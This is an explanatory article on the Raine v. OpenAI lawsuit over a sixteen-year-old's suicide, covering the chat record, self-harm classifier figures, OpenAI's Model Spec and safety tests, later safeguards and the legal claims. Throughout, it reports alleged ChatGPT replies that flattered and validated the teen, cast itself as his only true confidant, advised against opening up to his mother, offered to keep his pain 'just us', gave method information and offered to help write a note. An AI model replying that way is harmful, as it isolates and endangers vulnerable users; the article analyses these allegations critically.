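# Raine v. OpenAI: the lawsuit over ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine

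## The lawsuit and the chat record

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit in the San Francisco Superior Court over the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old high-school student from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their *Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant over several months, gave him information on methods of suicide and steered him away from people who might have helped. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

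The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though another family had sued the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn. Many more followed, and *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, all before one San Francisco judge. Anyone in the United States thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and Find A Helpline lists crisis services in other countries.

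The Raines' claims about ChatGPT's part in their son's death are allegations, which they have undertaken to prove. Neither those claims nor OpenAI's contrary account is a finding, which a judge or jury makes after hearing both sides. Nisa Khan's KQED report *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The wording of the chats is better established than the rest, because OpenAI has publicly objected that the quoted passages are selective, not that they are false.

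Adam used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It came with a feature called memory, which saved details users mentioned and carried them into later conversations. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam left it on. His parents say the saved details included his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline".

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when the response is false or harmful. 404 Media reported that both users and OpenAI soon found GPT-4o overly sycophantic. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this in late April 2025, while withdrawing an update to the model. Adam had already died, so the admission is weaker evidence about the version he used than it appears to be in the complaint.

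### From homework to crisis

The family discovered the chats only after Adam's death. Matthew Raine (2025) told a Senate committee that the family got into Adam's phone about a week later, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. According to The Independent, he and his wife then spent ten days reading thousands of messages that went back to 1 September 2024.

In his early messages, Adam asked about schoolwork, including geometry, chemical formulas, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War. He also asked which universities were hard to get into and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine, and in October he used ChatGPT to study California's driving rules. A New York Times report in the AI Incident Database also lists politics, philosophy, girls and family drama among the topics, and says his father had thought of ChatGPT as a study aid. The complaint therefore quotes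 only a small part of the messages it draws on, although by the Raines' own count 67% of the conversations included mental-health themes.

In late autumn, Adam began to confide in ChatGPT. He asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to explore the feeling further. The Raines object that it did not suggest a mental-health professional. Adam also wrote that life seemed meaningless but that he loved his family and lived for them.

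In December he told ChatGPT that when his anxiety was bad he found the thought of suicide calming. ChatGPT acknowledged how hard this was to share, told him he was not alone and treated the thought as common. The excerpt the Raines quote includes no crisis line. They allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information on suicide methods when he asked, "sometimes" with crisis resources attached.

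On 10 March, Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. ChatGPT replied that what he described was suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". When he sent messages saying he would act that night, ChatGPT responded with what the Raines call "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", then continued the conversation. They allege that he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April and described each attempt to ChatGPT. After the last two, ChatGPT suggested medical attention. The family also allege that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or notified his parents.

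The Raines further allege that ChatGPT's replies in April romanticised Adam's plans, and that it offered to help him write a letter to his parents explaining his death. The opening summary of their complaint dates that offer to five days before he died, but the chronological account dates it to the early hours of 10 April, the day before his death. The *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, repeats the five-day figure in its opening. The discrepancy changes little about the substance of the allegation, but readers who have only the lawyers' arrangement of the chats depend on such dates.

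The last conversation ran into the early morning of 11 April. At 4:33 a.m., Adam uploaded a photograph related to his plan, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT answered his questions about it. His mother found him a few hours later.

### Validation and isolation

The family's argument rests mostly on two patterns in ChatGPT's replies. They allege that it validated nearly everything Adam expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts, and that it presented itself as the only listener who really knew him. The first pattern would reinforce the second, because a confidant that never objects is easier to approach than a mother or brother who might get frightened or angry, or might intervene.

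Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. It ended with "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The reply made Adam's relationship with his brother, which he had just described as close, seem shallower than his relationship with ChatGPT.

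The other example dates from 27 March, a few hours after Adam had told ChatGPT about another attempt. He had described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and continued, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It then offered to think through which person in his life might be safest to talk to, or to "keep it just here, just us".

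It is hard to imagine surrounding text that would make this second reply a good one, because Adam was describing a way of being rescued. Still, the lawyers' version has an ellipsis between ChatGPT's request and the sentence about being seen, and any omitted text could make the reply somewhat better or worse. The Raines also go beyond the quoted words when they write that ChatGPT "actively worked" to displace his family. The quotations are good evidence that ChatGPT gave such replies more than once. Evidence that OpenAI's designers preferred engagement to safety has to come from the company's rules and tests, because that claim is about people and their decisions.

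### The figures from the logs

The Raines also say that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. The ratio may make ChatGPT's conduct look worse than it was, because its answers tend to be longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that urges someone to ring a suicide helpline also adds to the total. The counts show how much the subject filled the conversations, but they are a poor measure of encouragement. According to the Raines, by March Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning.

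The other figures come from a self-harm classifier, which is software that gives a message or image a probability of containing self-harm content. OpenAI offers one in its Moderation API, a service to which outside developers can send text and images for scoring. The Raines write that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. Subtraction gives the bands:

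| Classifier's score | Flagged messages | Share of the 377 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or lower | 196 | 52% |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% |

If a company set its software to act only when a single message scored above 90%, the software would act on 23 of Adam's flagged messages and pass over the other 354. It could instead count flags per week, at any score. The Raines put that number at two or three in December 2024 and at more than 20 by April 2025, so a threshold of ten a week would have been crossed by April but not in December. A rule that looks at one message at a time ignores the accumulation of flags, which held most of the information.

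In the amended complaint, the Raines write that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, a roughly tenfold rise similar to the rise in flags. If his December use was similar to January's, about 1% of his messages were flagged at both the start and the end of the period. The increase in weekly flags would then reflect heavier use at least as much as darker content. Both are reasons for concern in a distressed sixteen-year-old, but an alert based on the proportion of flagged messages might never have triggered.

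The two complaints give different daily totals. The original says the volume eventually exceeded 650 messages a day, while the amended one gives the "more than 300" just mentioned. The first figure counts messages "exchanged between" Adam and GPT-4o, so it may include both sides of the conversation while the second includes only his. That would roughly match, since half of 650 is 325. Or one figure may be a peak and the other a typical day. Neither complaint explains its figure, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

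The timing of the scores matters more. The Raines write that OpenAI's systems documented Adam's decline "in real-time" and scored every message and image as it arrived. But they do not explain how they obtained internal scores from a company they were only then beginning to sue. Anyone with a transcript can run it through the Moderation API afterwards, and the family had the transcripts. Their wording also shifts when they turn to the analysis of whole conversations, which they write "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. That wording describes an analysis that nobody did at the time.

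The complaint does not establish whether the scores were calculated in real time or later, though OpenAI's internal records presumably could. If they were calculated in real time, OpenAI's systems held hundreds of warnings about a child that led to no action. If they were calculated later, they show only that OpenAI had a tool capable of producing those warnings, which is still serious.

The classifier gave Adam's final photograph a self-harm risk of 0%. The Raines cite OpenAI's documentation for a detection accuracy of up to 99.8%. The tool's failure on the image that mattered most counts against that figure, and against any argument that a simple automatic cut-off would have saved him. ChatGPT's written reply to the same photograph acknowledged what he was asking about, so the chat model had detected the danger in some form. The family argues that months of earlier conversation should have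 counted, whatever the score of one image.

### OpenAI's reading of the same chats

OpenAI filed its answer, the formal reply to the claims, on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the main points.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times. The Washington Post analysed account data provided by the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life*. The two totals could both be correct, since advice to talk to a trusted person may count in one and not in the other. The family does not deny that such messages exist. Matthew Raine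 saw them "again and again" in the chats, particularly when his son sought specific information, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

The two sides dispute how effective those messages were. OpenAI treats each one as a safeguard that worked. The Raines call them perfunctory because, they say, ChatGPT would give Adam the helpline and then, when he pressed, the information too. Settling the dispute would require reading what followed every referral, not just counting the referrals. They would be a strong defence if each one ended the dangerous part of the conversation, but close to the opposite if that part continued after each one.

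OpenAI also points out that Adam told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The family's own filing supports this. It quotes a message in which he says the thoughts began at about age eleven, so ChatGPT cannot have been their origin. But this history does not obviously help OpenAI on whether ChatGPT made them worse, since safeguards exist to protect young people who are already at risk.

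OpenAI also relies on Adam's statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted ones, and that they had ignored him. The chat record is a limited source on this point because it contains only what a boy in despair told a chatbot, without the other people's side. The complaint includes one such episode from March, in which Adam hoped his mother would notice that something was wrong and reported that she had said nothing. His father says the family had no idea Adam was suicidal, and the two accounts can both be true.

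In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. The company says it limited the sensitive evidence it cited in public and gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The objection has some basis, because the family's lawyers cut many of ChatGPT's replies with ellipses and at one point replaced a reply with a bracketed note that ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources. But OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is also a selection, and outsiders cannot check it against the sealed file. In an update of 17 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what should become public. The family had the most privacy to lose, so its request for more openness does not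 suggest that it feared the context.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing". Claims Journal reports that he accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else, even arguing that Adam broke its terms of use "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

### Transcripts and cause

A few selected passages from the transcripts are enough to establish that ChatGPT produced particular sentences, on particular dates, to a user who had given his age and described his intentions. Good replies elsewhere would not change that, but only the full record can show how typical those passages were.

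Whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death is harder to establish, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. The Independent quotes Matthew Raine as saying, "He would be here but for ChatGPT". Parmy Olson, in a column critical of ChatGPT that the Butler Eagle carried, thought it impossible to know why Adam took his own life, and noted that he was more isolated than most teenagers after deciding to finish the school year online at home. Laura Reiley, whose daughter had also confided in ChatGPT, told the Buffalo television station WKBW that she cannot know whether being without the chatbot would have made her daughter "more inclined to confide in a person".

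The answer also depends on which alternative is considered. If Adam had never used ChatGPT, he would still have had the suicidal thoughts he said began when he was eleven, and the chats don't show whom he would have told or whether he would have looked for the same information elsewhere. If ChatGPT had behaved the same way but alerted his parents in March, the comparison is somewhat clearer, because he was writing that he wanted someone to stop him and the people who could have tried did not know. Even then, the transcripts cannot establish that they would have succeeded. Unsealing every message would answer OpenAI's charge of selective quotation but would not resolve this uncertainty.

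## OpenAI's own rules, safety tests and changes to ChatGPT

The Raines' most serious charge concerns decisions inside OpenAI that do not appear in any transcript. In the amended complaint, they allege that the company removed a protection for suicidal users twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, because refusals cut conversations short. A press summary of the filing, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes this as a shift in the family's case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The rules the family cites are at least partly public, and their wording supports the charge less well than the family's paraphrase.

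### Three versions of the rules

The oldest version of the rules is a set of guidelines that OpenAI wrote in July 2022 for the human reviewers who rated sample answers during training. The model generalised from those ratings to new questions. OpenAI released part of the guidelines in February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* The Raines quote a passage that says the assistant should refuse requests for "inappropriate content" with a reply such as "I can't answer that". One listed category is self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it.

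The Raines read this as a ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", which is much broader than the wording. A boy who writes that he feels suicidal is not requesting content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, though asking for methods probably would count as such a request. When the guidelines came out, Fortune (2023) also took them to be about requests for inappropriate content.

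OpenAI released only the part of its reviewers' instructions on political and controversial topics, so the reviewers may have had separate instructions about people in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. If so, OpenAI was training its models to respond supportively more than a year before the family says it introduced this behavior. But OpenAI published that statement on the day the Raines sued, and the reviewers' full instructions from 2023 would be better evidence than either side's description.

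On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec, its published document on how its models are meant to behave. The cloud company DaoCloud hosts a copy, *Large Language Model Spec*. OpenAI noted in this first draft that it had not yet used the document in its current form, so the text is unlikely to have caused GPT-4o's behaviour at launch. OpenAI published the next edition, *Model Spec* (2025), on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died.

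| Version | Requests for self-harm content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse | Not covered in the quoted passage |
| May 2024 | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Listen, encourage support, give crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | The same ban, word for word | The same aims, with more on acknowledging feelings; "should never change or quit the conversation" |

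The allegation of a second removal is based mostly on headings. The February edition leaves self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and has a separate section called "Take extra care in risky situations". But the ban also has its own section, with no condition about imminence and an example in which the assistant refuses a request for advice on suicide. The press summary is therefore wrong to infer that OpenAI had reduced the ban to preventing "imminent" harm, so that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not immediate. The Raines acknowledge the sentence stating the ban in their amended complaint, but argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

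They also call continued engagement the "primary directive". But OpenAI ranked the self-harm ban above the advice on supportive conversation, giving the ban "Platform" authority and the advice only "User" authority. Higher-ranked instructions override lower ones, according to the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The February text also warned against "normalizing harmful behavior" and "pretending to know what the user is going through". ChatGPT's claim to have seen everything about Adam, when his brother had not, seems to conflict with the second warning. Several of the replies in the complaint look like breaches of OpenAI's rules, which suggests the model did not follow them reliably. OpenAI concedes in the October edition that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

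Part of the family's criticism still holds. By February 2025 OpenAI had told its model never to leave a conversation about mental health, but its examples each covered a single exchange. In one, the assistant refuses, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. That is a sensible answer the first time, but it doesn't show what the model should do when the same teenager comes back every night for weeks.

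The Raines also see a contradiction in the instruction to assume users have good intentions and not ask them to clarify. In the February rules, the sentence against asking is in a section on illegal behaviour, and other bans override it, so the written rules conflict less than the Raines suggest. The instruction could still matter in practice, because a model trained on examples can apply a habit learned on one subject to another.

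The press summary also links the February edition to Adam's decline. It puts the share of his chats containing self-harm language at 1.6% in January, 11% in March and 17% in April. Those shares rose far faster than the classifier's flags did relative to his use, so heavier use alone does not explain the change. But the decline began before February, and publishing a new edition of the document does not mean releasing a new model. In an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said the aims of the revision were customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. Proving that the real aim was longer conversations would require internal records.

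### Refusing information and refusing to talk

The complaint does not distinguish between ChatGPT refusing to give information on methods of self-harm while continuing to talk and refusing to talk at all. The case for withholding the information is strong. The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025) reports that chatbots gave such advice in tests by Northeastern University researchers. One of the researchers, Canca, said that suicidal episodes are often fleeting and that withholding access to means of self-harm during them can save lives.

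Clinicians are less united on whether the chatbot should keep talking. According to the Raines, a group of clinicians published an open letter on 17 September 2025 saying that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately reply that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then refer them to someone they trust or to the 988 line. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" doesn't direct the user to anyone who can help.

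OpenAI's rules, by contrast, treat a reply that changes the subject as a violation. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time might take such a reply as a reason not to disclose them again. But because ChatGPT is available at any hour, continuing the conversation could let it take the place of people who could intervene, which is what the Raines say happened to their son. The letter and OpenAI's rules both call for ChatGPT to direct the user to human help, but they differ on how much it should do after that.

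The clinicians OpenAI recruited to rate its models' answers often disagreed about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two raters each chose between two options at random.

### Short tests and long conversations

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for its new model GPT-5. The Raines cite the results it also included for GPT-4o. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in tests with one harmful question per conversation, but 73.5% in a test with several exchanges per conversation.

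Some of that drop probably comes from harder questions. OpenAI says in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it made the benchmark set, which includes the self-harm categories, deliberately challenging and built it around cases its models were getting wrong. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the score does not mean that GPT-4o mishandled a quarter of real conversations about suicide.

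Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. A model that answers safely 94% of the time, independently at each turn, would get through five turns without a lapse only about 73% of the time (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73), even if its safeguards did not weaken.

In its statement of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It said ChatGPT might offer a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A likely reason is that each reply depends on the conversation so far, and after hundreds of intimate messages that conversation looks little like the examples used in training. When a chat exceeds what the model can process, ChatGPT also cuts part of it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, so the model may lose an early warning sign.

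Adam used ChatGPT for hours a day over months, which differed from these tests more than the tests differed from each other. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" but gave no date, so it is unclear from the statement whether the company knew before April 2025. The Raines accuse OpenAI of hiding the problem until their lawsuit exposed it, but the company had published the 73.5% figure 19 days before they sued. They also call OpenAI's explanation that its safeguards weaken in long conversations a distraction, because they say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, safeguards that held up better over time would not have been enough.

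### The launch of GPT-4o

The family blames the gap in testing on a rushed launch. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's release to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI did months of planned safety evaluation in a week. They quote an employee who said the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

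This is fairly good evidence of a hurried review, but weaker evidence that the hurry affected Adam. The team that complained of being "squeezed" evaluated catastrophic risks, and with more time it would not necessarily have tested a long conversation with a suicidal teenager. OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to run such a test. At a TED event on the day Adam died, Altman defended the company's approach, saying that it learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". But the stakes were not low for some users, because teenagers were already confiding in ChatGPT.

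The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 revealed a similar oversight. According to Raine and Raine, the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. An agreeable answer that looks harmless in a single exchange can become harmful when the user returns to it every day. Still, the withdrawal shows that OpenAI could reverse a change quickly once it recognised a problem.

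### Changes after the lawsuit

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Parents can link their account to their teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings. If software detects possible signs of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless they have opted out. The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). A month earlier, OpenAI had described human review only for users who planned to harm other people.

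The Raines write that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. That is inaccurate for the system OpenAI announced, but they are right that parents must find the controls and switch them on. Matthew Raine had thought of ChatGPT as a study aid and might have seen no reason to do so. The family also cites a Washington Post test from early October in which a reporter got around the controls within minutes. The test shows that a determined teenager could do the same, but it does not measure how many do or how well the alerts work for families whose accounts stay linked.

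On 7 May 2026 OpenAI extended alerts to adults who opt in (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. ChatGPT warns the user before any alert, and human reviewers aim to decide within an hour whether to send it. The contact learns that self-harm came up but does not see the chat.

OpenAI introduced age prediction on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals the software uses, including the age of the account, the hours of activity and the age the user has given. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get extra protections, now called ChatGPT for Teens. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, which deletes their selfie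 or identity document within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Age prediction may not have been needed in Adam's case, since his parents say ChatGPT's memory already held his age. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had added protections for users it knew to be minors, and its records should show which of these, if any, applied to Adam's account.

OpenAI also changed which model answers users in distress. It announced the plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). By October, according to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), software was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company's tests give this change some support. In the GPT-5.1 system card, GPT-5's reasoning version scored 97.9% on self-harm instructions, against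 85.8% for the August version of the faster default model. But the switch depends on the software detecting the distress. OpenAI also reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images, which is worrying because Adam's last conversation included a photograph.

GPT-4o was still available, including to minors, when the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

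In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The Raines object that none of its eight members specialises in suicide prevention or acute mental health care. By that month, more than 170 clinicians from a separate OpenAI network, including psychiatrists and psychologists, had worked on ChatGPT's responses, which partly answers the objection. Both groups advise OpenAI, which makes the decisions.

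OpenAI also revised its Model Spec on 27 October 2025, making support for users' real-world relationships more explicit. On 18 December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, set out in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Under these principles, ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals and take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. A model that followed them would not have offered to keep Adam's pain "just us". Like the February 2025 rules, however, they only describe intended behaviour.

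While OpenAI was adding these protections, it was planning to loosen others. On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and would relax the restrictions in most cases. Adults could choose a more human-like ChatGPT, and verified adults would have access to erotica from December. The Raines took this as proof that OpenAI still put engagement first. Altman denied that the aim was to maximise use. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked January's age checks to the planned adult content, so the tool that protects teenagers also helps OpenAI relax restrictions for adults.

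### How well the newer models respond

Thirteen days after Altman's post, OpenAI published its evidence. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users given in a January 2026 report carried by LexisNexis. The estimate is rough, because software that catches most such conversations also flags many harmless ones.

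Automated graders found that the GPT-5 model updated on 3 October behaved as OpenAI intended 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. The failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, which is a real improvement, but 9% is still high for a problem described as mitigated, even on a hard test. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not give GPT-4o's rate of undesired answers, so the number that remained could be large or small. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, and it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of them.

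The scores are less stable than they look. OpenAI published results for the same two GPT-5 models in the October addendum and again in the GPT-5.1 system card:

| Self-harm test | Published in | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | October addendum | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Intent | GPT-5.1 card | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Instructions | October addendum | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5.1 card | 85.8% | 94.3% |

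Both documents show the improvement on instructions, but only the first shows the improvement on intent. OpenAI had cautioned that its measurements would change and might not be comparable over time, so differences of a few points between models mean little unless the test is the same.

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests that simulate extended conversations about self-harm, which are closer to the way Adam used ChatGPT than its earlier tests. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 84.5%, GPT-5.2 Instant 92.0% and GPT-5.3 Instant 91.1%. When OpenAI tried GPT-5.3 Instant on live traffic, it saw no rise in undesirable self-harm responses, and it said it would investigate why the offline and live results differed. Live traffic is better evidence about real users than simulations are, but both measure ChatGPT's replies, not whether those replies lead people to call anyone for help.

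## The legal claims, the defences and the later lawsuits

In the amended complaint, Adam Raine's parents make seven claims: strict product liability for ChatGPT's design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival claim. They sue Altman personally on all but the unfair-competition claim. They also sue ten employees and ten investors whom they cannot yet name.

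### Design and warnings

Under strict product liability, a company is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, whereas negligence requires proof that it failed to take such care. The Raines' negligence claims therefore depend on OpenAI's conduct, such as the hurried launch of GPT-4o, while the strict liability claims depend on what ChatGPT was like when Adam used it.

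California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines need to satisfy only one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The Raines argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him information on methods of suicide, or expect its safety features to weaken in normal use. Most parents would probably agree. OpenAI could answer that people have no settled expectations about how such new software should handle months of talk with a suicidal user, when even the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about individual replies.

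Under California's risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company must justify the design. The Raines argue that because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, OpenAI could also have made it stop conversations about self-harm. The copyright refusals show that this was feasible, but not that it would have been safer, since refusing to talk to someone in crisis can do far more harm than refusing to provide a chapter of a novel.

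Alerting the parents of a minor who keeps describing suicide attempts would largely avoid that drawback. OpenAI launched such alerts less than six months after Adam died, which suggests they were feasible earlier. California courts let plaintiffs use later safety changes as evidence of a defect in strict liability cases, though not to prove negligence.

The failure-to-warn claims concern what OpenAI told users and parents about emotional dependency and the limits of its safeguards. The strict liability claim covers dangers that were known or knowable when OpenAI released the product, while the negligence claim depends on what a reasonably careful company would have disclosed. The Raines argue that a proper warning would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use. This is plausible only if the warning would have reached them and changed how they saw ChatGPT.

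### Unfair competition and the two claims over the death

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Raines argue that OpenAI broke the criminal law against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide, and that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence. The criminal-law argument looks difficult because, even if OpenAI deliberately chose to keep suicidal users talking, that would not prove that anyone there deliberately encouraged a suicide.

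In this claim, the Raines ask for no money beyond a refund of the monthly subscription Adam had paid since at least January 2025. It is also the claim under which they ask for court orders.

The wrongful-death claim is for the parents' own losses, including Adam's companionship, the funeral costs and the support he might have given them later. The survival claim lets them seek the damages Adam could have sought had he lived, including those for his suffering before he died.

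For the product and negligence claims, the Raines must show that OpenAI's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the death. In California that means a factor a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the case by themselves. Generally, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A jury would have to decide what was more likely than not.

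### The amended complaint and the orders sought

The original complaint already included claims for strict liability, negligence and wrongful death, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025. The October version put more weight on the allegation that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules, and added later events such as the parental controls and Altman's plan to relax restrictions.

OpenAI's intentions are irrelevant to strict liability, but they matter for punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The Raines allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Their paraphrase of the Model Spec differs from its actual wording, and this could hurt them most in seeking punitive damages.

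They ask the court to order OpenAI to:

- verify the age of ChatGPT users
- require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors
- end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm or suicide
- report minors' suicidal thoughts to their parents
- build in refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get around
- display warnings about psychological dependency
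- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

OpenAI's age prediction and parental alerts are weaker versions of some of the measures the Raines want the court to order. The main difference is that a court could enforce an order, while OpenAI can withdraw a voluntary measure. Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines also ask that OpenAI delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors, but they leave this out of their final list of requests.

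### OpenAI's defences

In its answer, OpenAI denied the claims generally and raised defences including lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. Defendants usually list every defence they might need, so the list does not show which ones OpenAI would rely on at trial.

OpenAI disputes causation by pointing to Adam's earlier risk factors and ChatGPT's many referrals to help. It could also argue that courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another's suicide, because they see the final decision as breaking the chain of causation. The Raines' best reply is that the safeguards were meant to prevent that decision. If a safeguard exists because some users may try to end their lives, such an attempt is foreseeable and should not break the chain.

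OpenAI's fallback argument is that any harm came from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest of these to defend, because OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users. Comparative fault is a more limited argument, because a jury that accepted it could assign part of the blame to Adam or others and reduce the damages without clearing OpenAI.

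The company also cites its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI did not check for consent, and the Raines say ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age. The ban on self-harm is also in tension with the instruction that ChatGPT stay in conversations with people in distress. OpenAI could reply that the terms allow users to confide suicidal thoughts but not to ask about methods. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain why ChatGPT allegedly answered the questions the terms prohibited.

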